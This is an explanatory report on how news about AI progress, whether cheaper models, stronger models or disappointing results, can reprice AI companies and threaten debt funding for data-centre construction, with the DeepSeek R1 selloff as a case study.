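# How good or bad news about AI progress can cause financial panics and cut off funding for computing power

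## How the AI buildout is paid for, and what a financial panic is

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies train and run their systems on very large numbers of specialised chips. Most of this computing power, or *compute*, comes from data centres, large buildings with heavy power connections and their own cooling. The *buildout*, the construction of data centres, power supply and chip capacity for AI, has grown so fast since 2022 that most of the companies behind it no longer cover its cost from their own income and borrow a growing share of the money. Their share prices depend on profits that investors expect years from now. Lenders and shareholders therefore watch *progress news*, meaning information about what AI systems can do, what they cost to train and run, or how much customers will pay for them. If such news quickly changes the expectations of enough lenders and shareholders, money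 for further construction could become expensive or stop coming.

### What the buildout costs

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 200-megawatt data-centre campus costs about $8.2 billion. Roughly two-thirds of that pays for computing equipment, and the rest pays for property and power infrastructure. Running continuously, such a campus uses about as much electricity as 170,000 average American households. A one-gigawatt campus, which is five times as large, costs about $41 billion.

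Money a firm spends on long-lived assets of this kind is *capital spending*, or capex. Five giant cloud companies, the *hyperscalers*, do most of it: Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and Alphabet, the parent of Google. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, their combined capital spending rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 exceed $800 billion. He expects the American buildout to cost about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.6% of the country's annual output, a larger share than the canals, the railroads, electrification or the highways took in their day.

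*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, makes a much less alarming comparison. It puts spending on data centres and chip factories at about 1% of US output in mid-2025, half the size of the rise in technology investment during the dot-com boom of the 1990s. The two estimates are compatible, since this one describes the recent past and the earlier one is mostly a forecast. The forecast assumes that somebody will supply an average of well over a trillion dollars a year until 2032.

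### Who builds and who pays

Chipmakers such as Nvidia and Broadcom sell the equipment. Hyperscalers buy most of it and own most of the large data centres. *Neoclouds*, younger companies such as CoreWeave, borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. The *AI labs*, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, develop the most advanced models and need the compute, but their building plans cost far more than they make in profit. A lab therefore seldom buys its own data centre. Instead, it commits to paying rent for some years, and another company borrows against that commitment to build the data centre. When a lab rents through a hyperscaler, it benefits from the hyperscaler's good credit. Some chipmakers also invest in, lend to or guarantee their own customers, a practice known as *circular financing*.

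The lenders are banks, bond buyers, and *private credit*, meaning investment funds and insurers that lend directly, outside the banks and the public bond markets. A private-credit fund negotiates each loan with the borrower and usually keeps it until the borrower repays. Stefan Hepp gives rough sizes for the main funding channels in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*

| Channel | What stands behind the loan | Approximate amount |
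|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler bonds | The general credit of the company | $520 billion |
| Project and data-centre finance | One facility and the rent from its tenants | $250 billion |
| Private credit | Terms vary from deal to deal | $200 billion |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | The income from particular assets | $60 billion |
| Loans to specialist compute providers | Chips and other equipment | $35 billion |

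The private-credit figure is Hepp's own estimate, because nobody can observe the total, though Aldasoro and colleagues also arrive at a little over $200 billion. Half of the money in the table is lending to some of the world's most creditworthy companies. The rest depends more directly on particular buildings, chips and tenants. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lending vehicles hold the riskier slices of the debt behind data-centre developers, according to Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026), which covers the November 2026 stability report by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Federal Reserve also put the largest American banks' exposure to technology firms, developers, private-credit vehicles and utilities at close to $1 trillion.

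### From profits to borrowing

Until recently, none of this would have much affected the pace of construction, because the hyperscalers paid for it out of income. In December 2025, Bank of America analysts still judged that cash could cover the five companies' near-term capital spending, and expected them to take in $577 billion of operating cash flow that year (Fortune, 2025). But according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, the research group Epoch AI found that capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by 23%. Epoch AI projected that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

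In 2025, cash flow was about 1.4 times capital spending. With spending growing 70% a year and cash flow growing 23%, the ratio of spending to cash flow rises by a factor of about 1.4 a year (1.70 ÷ 1.23), so spending would catch up with cash flow in about a year.

*Free cash flow* is the operating cash a company has left after capital spending. It turned negative in 2026 at most US hyperscalers, according to a European Central Bank (ECB) finding reported in Croucher's *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (2026). A company in this position can still report healthy profits, because accountants spread the cost of a chip over the years it is used, while the company has to pay the supplier up front. It can cover the shortfall by drawing down savings, selling new shares, as Alphabet did to raise $85 billion, or borrowing. The hyperscalers have mostly borrowed by selling bonds. According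 to Chicago Booth, they issued an average of about $28 billion a year between 2020 and 2024 and about $120 billion in 2025, then passed the 2025 figure in the first half of 2026. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects more than $305 billion for the whole of 2026.

Those figures cover only the hyperscalers. The Federal Reserve counted every borrower with debt related to advanced computing and found more than $680 billion of new debt in 2026 by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. These borrowers accounted for less than 6% of new investment-grade debt from American non-financial companies in 2023 and about 31% in 2026. A change in bond investors' views on AI would now affect nearly a third of that market.

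Future commitments come on top of the debt. Lichtenberg writes that, in the same report, the Federal Reserve counted more than $1 trillion of leases that seven large technology firms had signed but that had not yet begun, and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. A take-or-pay contract obliges the buyer to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. A residual value guarantee obliges a firm to make up the shortfall if a building or machine turns out to be worth less than agreed. The ECB's total is higher, at more than $4 trillion, as Lichtenberg reported in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (2026), but it adds Anthropic to the seven firms and is calculated differently.

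Neither sum is ordinary debt, because both include payments due many years from now, and a guarantee costs nothing unless something goes wrong. Still, much of what they include serves the same purpose as debt. Often a *special-purpose vehicle* (a separate company that owns one project and carries its loans) borrows against a hyperscaler's promise to pay rent, and the loan never appears among the hyperscaler's liabilities. The BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* calls this "shadow borrowing".

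The hyperscalers are not in financial difficulty, as Hepp stresses, but investors now have a say in their building plans. A company that pays for construction out of its income can ignore its share price and its bankers for years, while one that spends more than it earns needs investors to agree to more funding every few months.

### What a share price rests on

A share entitles its owner to a part of a company's future profits. A dollar of profit next year is worth less than a dollar today, since the buyer has to wait for it and may never get it. Investors therefore shrink each expected profit by a *discount rate*, r, the yearly return they require for waiting and for bearing the risk:

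Present value of the profit in year t = expected profit in year t ÷ (1 + r)^t

Share price = the sum of these present values over all future years ÷ the number of shares

Strictly, the formula should use the cash that shareholders can eventually receive, but profit will do here.

Two imaginary companies, Near and Far, will each earn one profit and then close. Near will earn $110 million a year from now, and Far will earn $259 million ten years from now. With r at 10%, each is worth $100 million today. Suppose investors based both forecasts on AI profits growing 40% a year, and news lowers that assumption to 35%. Near's expected profit falls by about 4%, which reduces its value to about $96 million. Far's expected profit falls by about 30% because the slower growth compounds over ten years, which reduces its value to about $70 million. A rise in interest rates also lowers Far's value more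 than Near's. If r goes from 10% to 12% and the expected profits don't change, Near falls to $98 million and Far to $83 million.

Many of the companies in the buildout resemble Far. A hyperscaler's share price is steadied by large current earnings from advertising, retail or ordinary cloud services, while an AI lab or a neocloud has much less current income to steady its value. ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić writes in the foreword to the bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that current valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations". Such expectations shift, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) records repeated swings between July and November 2026 in how much investors expected AI companies to earn.

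The *credit spread*, the extra interest that a borrower pays above a safe rate, measures how worried lenders are about a company. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private-credit funds charged AI companies a spread of 6.2 percentage points and other borrowers 6.1, as if AI were an ordinary risk, while share prices implied extraordinary profits. They conclude that either lenders underestimate the danger or shareholders overestimate future profits. But lenders and shareholders may both be right, because a lender gets back the same sum whether profits double or grow tenfold. A small chance of enormous success therefore raises the share price without affecting the interest rate. Still, the similar spreads suggest that lenders had not yet begun to treat AI as a special danger at the time of the study, and could still do so later.

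### Repricing, bubble and panic

A *repricing* is a fast, large change in the market price of shares or debt after investors revise their expectations. Far's fall from $100 million to $70 million is an example. Nobody had to sell, and if the news was right, the lower price is correct.

A *bubble* is a period before prices fall when buyers pay more than any sober forecast of profits would support, usually because they expect to resell at a higher price. Observers can rarely be sure at the time that they are in a bubble, because they disagree about the forecast. A technology can still be useful even if investors overpaid for it. Telecom companies laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s and many went bankrupt, but demand eventually caught up and the networks were used.

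A *financial panic* is a repricing that feeds on itself, because falling prices force or frighten more holders into selling or lenders into withdrawing. Holders are often forced to sell because they have borrowed money. Suppose an investment fund holds $10 million of Far's shares and owes a bank $5 million for them, on condition that the loan never exceeds 60% of the shares' value. After the bad news, the shares are worth $7 million and the loan is 71% of their value. To get back to 60%, the fund has to sell $2 million of shares and use the money to pay down the loan, even if its managers think the price is much too low. The sale pushes the price down further, other funds cross their own limits and have to sell too, and Far's value ends up below the $70 million that the news alone would justify. Fear can also cause a panic without any such rule, because a lender who suspects that other lenders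 are about to leave has a good reason to leave first.

In practice, repricing and panic can overlap. In one week of November 2026, the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American share index, fell 10%, and the well-known analyst Dan Ives called the selling panic-driven. According to Morningstar, the Bank of England thought some hedge funds had amplified the moves by cutting their borrowing, with little effect on wider markets. By the definitions above, this was a repricing with some panic in it. As Croucher points out, a lasting correction and a passing panic look alike while they are happening.

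Funding can also run out without a panic, and construction could stall without a sudden fall in the stock market. Unlike the banks of 2008, many lenders to the buildout do not depend on short-term funds that can be withdrawn overnight. Chicago Booth therefore expects trouble, if it comes, to take the form of failed refinancings, delayed projects and losses that surface slowly.

### Takeoff and the money it needs

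Some researchers expect a *takeoff*, a period in which AI capability rises very fast, partly because AI does much of the work of improving AI. Both the AI systems doing this research and the experiments they run would require compute. If a takeoff requires more compute than already exists, the buildout must continue during the takeoff, and investors must keep paying for it as startling news keeps arriving.

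Disappointing news about AI progress could cut off the funding that further progress needs, because it directly lowers expected profits. Good news might do the same. For example, a much cheaper model, such as the Chinese system DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, is an advance in AI but also a reason to wonder whether the world needs so many chips.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) concludes that finance is unlikely to limit compute in the near term. Its evidence is Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Investors have since lent nearly all of the $50 billion, much of it before Anthropic's revenue took off. This is strong evidence that lenders will fund a lab far ahead of its income, but weaker evidence that they trust the lab itself, because most of the loans carry some form of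 support from Broadcom or Google. The example also comes from a period of very good news, in which Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion to more than $47 billion in the five months to May 2026. Epoch AI expects even larger deals if the labs and the market keep growing, and investors' belief in that growth depends on news about AI progress.

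## How news about AI progress changes what AI companies are worth

News about AI progress can change both the profits that investors expect from a company and the rate they use to discount those profits. The same news may have opposing effects on what companies are worth. If a new model does the same work with a tenth of the chips, AI becomes more useful, but the world may need fewer chips. If a model is good enough to speed up the whole economy, it could raise both AI profits and interest rates, and higher rates make future profits worth less today. Disappointing news has a simpler effect, because it lowers expected profits for nearly every company in the buildout.

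### Cheaper AI and the demand for chips

Suppose that researchers find a way to get more work out of each chip. Let e be the output per unit of compute, measured for instance in *tokens*, the fragments of text that models read and write and that labs charge for. Let k be the cost of a unit of compute. If competition holds prices down to cost, the price of AI services is

p = k ÷ e

How much more AI customers buy at a lower price depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, η. This is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If η is the same at every price, the quantity that customers buy is

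Q = A × p^(−η)

where A stands for everything else that affects demand, such as how many firms have learned to use AI. The compute needed is this quantity divided by the output of each unit of compute:

C = Q ÷ e = A × k^(−η) × e^(η − 1)

So if A and k stay the same, the compute needed is proportional to e^(η − 1). Greater efficiency reduces the compute each task needs, but it also lowers the price, which increases the number of tasks.

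After a tenfold gain in efficiency, each unit of AI needs a tenth of the compute. If the price elasticity of demand (η) is 0.8, customers buy about 6.3 times as much AI, so chip demand falls to about 63% of its old level. If η is 1.3, they buy about 20 times as much and chip demand doubles. When η is above 1, greater efficiency increases total compute use, which economists call the *Jevons paradox*. Jevons observed in 1865 that better coal engines had increased coal consumption (*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, 2025).

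The derivation assumes that labs pass their savings on to customers. If a lab with no close competitors kept its price unchanged after the tenfold gain, customers would have no reason to buy more. The lab would need 90% less compute for the same sales and would keep the savings as profit. A model that is cheaper to run is therefore worse for chipmakers, at least at first, when competition doesn't force the lab to cut its price.

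Nobody knows η for AI compute with any precision, and small differences matter a great deal. Between the two examples, η differs by 0.5 and chip demand by a factor of three. The most direct estimates come from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Several providers often sell the same open-source model there at different prices, so the researchers could see how daily sales responded to price while the model stayed the same. They estimated an elasticity of about 1.1. (A cruder comparison, which ignored differences in quality between models, gave 0.55.)

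An elasticity of 1.1 would raise chip demand by about a quarter after a tenfold efficiency gain. But some of the measured response comes from customers switching providers, which doesn't increase total use. The elasticity of the whole market must therefore be lower, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that the Jevons paradox is unlikely to operate in the short run. Estimates for older forms of rented computing fall both above and below 1. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects an estimate of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud service in 2013 and more recent ones of 0.63 to 0.94 and about 0.5. At 0.5, a tenfold gain would remove two-thirds of chip demand.

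Over several years, A matters as well as η. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. Yet the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025, because they switched to better models. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes another way for demand to shift. When tokens become cheap, developers build more elaborate agents, programs that call a model many times to finish one task, so each task uses more tokens.

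*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* goes further and treats reasoning models' demand for computation as virtually unlimited, arguing that more computation keeps improving their answers. This seems too strong, since someone has to find each improvement worth paying for. In 2025, most OpenRouter customers chose models well below the best available.

Chipmakers can be safe even without unlimited demand. In the example with η at 0.8, a 58% rise in A would restore chip demand to its old level. That is a modest increase in an industry where Anthropic's revenue grew fivefold in five months. The hyperscalers' spending also kept rising after DeepSeek R1. The danger from a cheaper model is mostly in the months before new uses appear. A chipmaker with large savings can wait for them more easily than a neocloud with a loan payment due next quarter.

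### Who gains and who loses

Even if investors knew how total chip demand would respond, they would still have to work out which companies gain. The table shows the expected effect of each kind of news on the value of a company's shares or, for lenders, of their loans. A plus means a rise, a minus means a fall, and ± means the value could rise or fall.

| | Cheaper model | Stronger model | New rival | Disappointing result |
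|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chipmakers** | ± Depends on whether η is above 1 | + More tasks justify buying compute | + One more buyer, unless it uses other chips | − Customers order fewer chips |
| **AI labs** | ± Costs fall, but competition may push prices down further | ± Its maker gains and other labs fall behind | − Customers can leave or bargain | − Revenue forecasts fall and new funding is harder to raise |
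| **Hyperscalers** | ± Running AI costs less, but existing data centres may earn lower rents | + More customers rent compute | ± A possible new tenant, but a weaker old one | − Data centres may stand partly empty, though building fewer saves cash |
| **Software firms** | + The AI inside their products costs less | − Customers may use the model instead of the software | + AI suppliers compete on price | + The threat of replacement recedes |
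| **Lenders** | − Chips that secure loans may lose value | ± AI tenants become safer borrowers and software firms riskier ones | − The tenant behind a loan may lose income | − Borrowers have less income and find it harder to refinance |

These signs apply to surprises, so a good model is disappointing if investors expected an even better one. The lenders' row is more negative than the others because a lender collects only the agreed interest, however good the news.

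The effect of a new rival is perhaps the hardest to judge. Labs do not lead this market for long. According to Demirer and colleagues, Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's usage at some point in 2025, and none of the ten most popular models in December existed in February. An investor who values a lab for its current model is therefore relying on the lab's ability to produce the next one.

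But a new model doesn't necessarily take customers from other labs. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it replaced Anthropic's previous model almost one for one and hardly affected other labs, while Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to bring in new usage. A low price doesn't guarantee success either. Open-source models cost almost 90% less than closed ones of similar measured ability, yet their share of usage peaked at about 45% in August 2025 and fell back to 25% by December. So a cheap rival threatens a lab's prices, but investors who assume customers will leave at once are probably overreacting.

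Investors may also react to an argument about AI, even without a new model. In February 2026 the research firm Citrini published an essay, set in 2028, in which companies replace white-collar workers with AI, the workers stop spending, and demand collapses. Share prices fell at about the time the essay spread, though the timing doesn't prove that it caused the fall. If it did, investors sold because they feared that very capable AI would harm the economy. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin, an economist, took the episode as a sign of how far ahead markets look. He doubted the essay's economics, however, because somebody has to receive the income from whatever the economy produces.

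### Interest rates and distant profits

AI that works extremely well could also lower share prices by raising the discount rate. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that people have less reason to save if they expect to be far richer in ten years, or expect humanity to be extinct by then. If enough people expect either, savings become scarce and borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract them, which raises the *real interest rate* (the rate after inflation).

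In the simplest version of their argument, the rate follows a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g ÷ σ

Here ρ measures how strongly people prefer spending now to spending later, and g is the yearly growth of consumption. The *elasticity of intertemporal substitution*, σ, measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use as their benchmark for AI that transforms the economy, gives 31%. If people saw a 5% chance of extinction each year, ρ would rise by about five percentage points, and so would the interest rate.

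Such rates would greatly reduce the present value of distant profits. Far, the imaginary company that will earn $259 million in ten years, is worth $100 million at a discount rate of 10% but only $42 million at 20%. Its expected profit would have to be 2.4 times as large for it to be worth $100 million at the higher rate.

Of course, faster growth should increase profits too. Consider a company whose profits grow for ever at the same rate as the economy. Ignoring risk, its value is this year's profit divided by (r − g). Substituting the Ramsey rule for r gives

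Value = profit ÷ (ρ + g × (1 ÷ σ − 1))

If σ is below 1, faster growth makes the denominator larger and the company's value falls. If σ is above 1, the value rises. Let ρ be 3% and let expected growth go from 2% to 3%. With σ at 0.5, the company's value drops from 20 times its profit to about 17 times. With σ at 2, it climbs from 50 times to about 67 times. (Chow and colleagues state this condition the wrong way round at one point, but their example, in which a σ of 0.1 makes share prices fall strongly, agrees with the formula.)

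Economists disagree about which case is realistic. The σ of 0.1 comes from a study of mortgage borrowers, while researchers who study asset prices usually assume a value above 1. Chow and colleagues also compared real interest rates with professional growth forecasts across many countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. Taken literally, that implies a σ of nearly 2, a value at which faster growth raises share prices. They put little trust in the exact number, and growth forecasts explained only a small part of the movement in rates.

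Chow and colleagues' *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* gives further reasons why progress towards transformative AI might not raise share prices. Human extinction would make every share worthless, a government might seize the profits, and the winning company might not be listed on a stock exchange.

Halperin noted in March 2026 that the real interest rate on 30-year US government debt was 2.75%. This was the highest in at least two decades, but well within the historical range. He concluded that investors did not confidently expect explosive growth, although they might expect growth of, say, 5%, which would be hard to detect in interest rates. He also thought that borrowing by AI labs and cloud companies was probably already pushing rates up.

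If he is right about what bond investors believe, a takeoff that changed their minds could make borrowing much more expensive while the buildout still depended on it. A company that borrowed the full $41 billion cost of a one-gigawatt campus would pay about $1.1 billion a year in interest at a real rate of 2.75%, and almost $13 billion at 31%. Some data centres might earn that much in an economy growing by 30% a year, but a company that had to refinance before its income caught up would be in serious trouble.

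### Bond yields around model releases

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested whether news about AI moves interest rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, first circulated in 2025 and updated in July 2026, covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. For each release, they tracked the *yields* on US government bonds (the yearly return a buyer gets by holding a bond until it is repaid) from 30 trading days before to 30 trading days after. They used this window because outsiders sometimes see a model early and investors may need time to digest it.

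Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the decline lasted for about six weeks after the release. To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, chance would produce a change this large about 4% of the time over a window of 15 trading days on either side of the release date. Over the full window of 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%, so the evidence for a lasting effect is weaker.

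Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 that looked like good news for AI progress, with no clear change around the other 13. The result held when they removed any single release, and its direction stayed the same when they removed two or three.

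If investors took the releases as a sign of faster growth, Chow and colleagues' argument would imply the opposite of this fall. Andrews and Farboodi show that in a simple model the fall could mean that investors lowered their forecasts of yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points for each release. Or investors may have come to think an extreme outcome less likely, whether extinction or an economy so abundant that money no longer matters. Over 30 releases, the first explanation would lower expected yearly growth by about 1.5 percentage points, which Andrews and Farboodi themselves consider surprisingly large.

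Other economists have tried to reconcile the falling yields with optimism about AI:

- Caleb Maresca, in an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), presents a model in which AI automates most human labour. Growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. As Andrews and Farboodi explain it, the gains go to people who own risky assets, and the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may become poorer.
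- Ricardo Caballero, whose model Andrews and Farboodi also discuss, starts from the fact that rich households save more of their income. If AI makes them richer, they save more, and interest rates fall.
- Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), suggest that AI-driven growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against a US government default, which one would expect to fall if this were the main reason.

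Researchers also disagree about which releases to count. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) starts from the first version of an earlier paper and adds *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Yields rose by about 0.1 percentage points around a typical open-weight release, and the total effect of open and closed releases together was hard to distinguish from zero. Investors may care whether open or closed models are winning the race, or there may be too few releases for a stable answer.

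The movement in safe yields was too small to matter much to the companies in the buildout. A fall of 0.1 percentage points in the discount rate would raise Far's value by less than 1%. A lower yield on government bonds also doesn't necessarily make it cheaper for AI companies to raise money, because shareholders demand a *risk premium*, an extra return for the danger of losses. In Maresca's model this premium grows from 6% to more than 20% as the safe rate falls. Shareholders would then require a higher total return, which would make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares.

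Andrews and Farboodi's results for corporate bonds bear more directly on funding for the buildout. Credit spreads widened around the 13 releases that looked like slow progress, and did not change significantly around the others. Lenders therefore seem to have grown warier of companies around disappointing models, as the table would suggest. But it is not clear that companies paid more to borrow, since the total yield on their bonds did not change significantly around those releases. The result also rests on only 13 events, and the bond indices covered investment-grade companies in general, many of which have little to do with AI.

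Neither Nvidia's shares nor the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, moved consistently around either kind of release. This result can miss shareholders' reactions to AI news, because they anticipate many releases and because releases with opposite effects can cancel out in an average. The main sample also excludes DeepSeek, so it was not designed to measure the effect of a cheap competitor appearing suddenly.

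### How prices can rise and fall without a mistake

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) shows that a long boom followed by a crash can happen even when every investor is rational. Their explanation depends on a change in the kind of risk that a new technology carries.

At first, only a few companies use the technology and nobody knows how productive it will be. Their shares are very risky, but the risk is *idiosyncratic*, meaning that it affects those companies and not the economy as a whole. An investor who owns a little of everything loses little if they fail, and so doesn't demand much extra return for holding them. As evidence accumulates that the technology works, expected profits and share prices rise.

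If a new technology succeeds, the whole economy is likely to adopt it. Its remaining risk then becomes *systematic*, meaning that a disappointment would hurt nearly every company and investors could not avoid the loss by diversifying. Investors demand a higher return for bearing this risk, so they discount future profits at a higher rate, which lowers share prices.

Suppose Far owns such a technology. Good test results raise its expected profit by half, from $259 million to about $389 million. At a discount rate of 10%, Far's value rises from $100 million to $150 million. Then companies everywhere begin to rely on the technology, and investors raise the discount rate to 15%. Far's value falls to $96 million, even though its expected profit is still about $389 million.

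Although the fall is logical, investors can't predict it and sell early because during the rise they don't yet know whether the economy will adopt the technology. Pástor and Veronesi derive the pattern only for technologies that succeed, and people can identify those only afterwards. They call the resulting bubbles "observable ex post but unpredictable ex ante".

"Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices" found support for its model in American share prices during the spread of the railroads, from 1830 to 1861, and of the internet, from 1992 to 2005. The model predicts that share prices rise and fall most when a technology is very uncertain and spreads quickly. AI fits that description at least as well as the railroads did. But prices might follow much the same path if investors had merely been too optimistic, so a crash in AI shares would not by itself show whether there had been a bubble.

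The distinction helps little if an investor has borrowed against the shares. A fund that borrowed half the price of its Far shares at the peak would now owe 78% of the shares' current value and would probably have to sell some of them, even though every investor has behaved rationally and the technology is a success.

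## Cheaper models: DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026

Twice in eighteen months, a Chinese lab released a strong new model and American technology shares fell sharply within days. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou lab attached to a hedge fund, released R1 in January 2025, and Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The S&P 500 fell by 1.5% both times, although only R1 was extremely cheap. Comparing the two helps separate investors' fear of cheap AI from their fear of another competitor.

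### From release to crash

R1 is a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. It roughly matched o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model, on tests of mathematics and science. DeepSeek also published R1's *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone could download and run it. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, an early version of o1, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, by a Bank of Italy economist (Taboga, 2026).

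DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January, a public holiday when American stock exchanges were closed. Investors showed little concern for the rest of that week. OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a very large joint venture to build American data centres. On Friday Meta said that it would buy more chips and raise its capital spending for the year by about half, to as much as $65 billion, and investors pushed its shares to a record, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's US$589 billion DeepSeek rout is largest in market history*.

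The investor Jeffrey Emanuel published a blog post about DeepSeek on Saturday 25 January, according to Construction Dive. On Sunday DeepSeek's free app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded app in Apple's US App Store. On Monday shares fell first in Tokyo, where SoftBank lost more than 8%, and then in New York, where Nvidia fell 17%. Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company in US stock market history and about twice the previous record.

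Nvidia's shares rose by around 8% on Tuesday, according to Morningstar's *DeepSeek revelation hits US chip stocks, ASX data centres and uranium*. They were still about 10% below Friday's close.

The week's delay is odd, because the information was public. DeepSeek had published its estimate of the training cost on 27 December 2024, a month before the crash. Perhaps few people outside the field had noticed. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) tracked posts about DeepSeek in 17 communities on the social network. AI researchers, computer scientists and engineers posted slightly more about it soon after 20 January. Groups further from the subject, such as economists, posted little about it until the 27th.

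Posting in most of these groups peaked on 28 January, a day after the crash, as did American Google searches for DeepSeek. The crash must therefore have caused some of the attention that people later used to explain it.

Some of the delay may have been sensible caution. At first investors had only DeepSeek's own test scores, and they learned more once outsiders had tried the model and millions of people had downloaded the app. But caution can't explain why they ignored the cost estimate for a month, because it was still unconfirmed on 27 January.

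### What the $5.6 million paid for

The famous figure of $5.576 million covers the computing used to train V3, the base model from which DeepSeek made R1. It leaves out all earlier research and the smaller experiments that DeepSeek ran to choose V3's design. DeepSeek then turned V3 into R1 through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the approaches that earned a good score. The computing for that stage cost about $294,000, but DeepSeek's researchers did not publish this figure until September 2025, so it played no part in the crash.

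A fair comparison uses the computing cost of other single training runs. Taboga quotes Stanford University's estimates of about $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. If DeepSeek's own figure for V3 is right, these models cost 14 to 34 times as much to train. Analysts later doubted that figure.

Press comparisons were often much less careful. AFP's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025) compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American technology companies had invested in AI. Those billions also pay for research, failed experiments, and data centres that serve customers for years. An investor who took the comparison literally would have concluded that the buildout was hundreds of times too large.

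R1's low price was better evidence than its training cost that AI was getting cheaper, because DeepSeek had published the weights and other companies could run the model on rented chips to see what it cost them. If a company could use a reasoning model for one twenty-seventh of OpenAI's price, the world might need far fewer chips, unless customers responded by using much more AI. Nvidia pointed to this second possibility on the day of the crash, when it said that running such models requires large numbers of its chips.

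### Which companies lost and which gained

The losses on 27 January spread along the buildout's supply chain. Broadcom, which also makes AI chips, fell more than 16%. Oracle, a Stargate partner, was down about 15% by mid-afternoon (McKenna, 2025, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*).

Shares in some power companies fell even further than Nvidia's. Vistra and Constellation Energy, two large electricity producers, lost over 28% and 20.8% respectively, and GE Vernova, which makes turbines, lost 21.5% (Hansen and Alpert, 2025, *AI Stock Rout*). Good (2025) reported for S&P Global that R1's lower electricity use had cast doubt on the reason these shares rose in 2024. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that AI made up about 75% of most forecasts of American electricity demand to 2030–35, presumably meaning the forecast growth in demand. Even after the crash, Vistra's shares cost more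 than twice as much as a year earlier.

An index of American utilities fell by only 3.6%, and Southern, Duke Energy and American Electric Power rose. These are mostly regulated companies with millions of ordinary customers, so their income depends less on new data centres. Apple gained 3.3% and Meta 1.9%. Meta's gain makes sense if shareholders expected its computing costs to fall soon.

Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, tested this pattern on a much larger group of companies. Zhao divided American companies into two halves by how often they had mentioned generative AI in calls with investors during 2023 and 2024. Zhao then measured their *abnormal returns*, the part of a share's movement that the general market does not explain, from 21 to 28 January.

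Companies in the half that talked more about AI gained 1.2% relative to the others. Zhao excluded AI suppliers from this comparison and measured them separately: developers of AI models and their hardware suppliers lost an average of 4.6%. That is far less than Nvidia's 17% loss, partly because it averages many companies and partly because the period includes Tuesday's rebound.

Zhao's window starts at the release, which is better than measuring only 27 January, a day picked because prices fell on it. Zhao found no difference between the two halves in the days before the release, and the gains of likely AI users did not reverse over the following month. This suggests that investors had learned something lasting about who would profit from AI.

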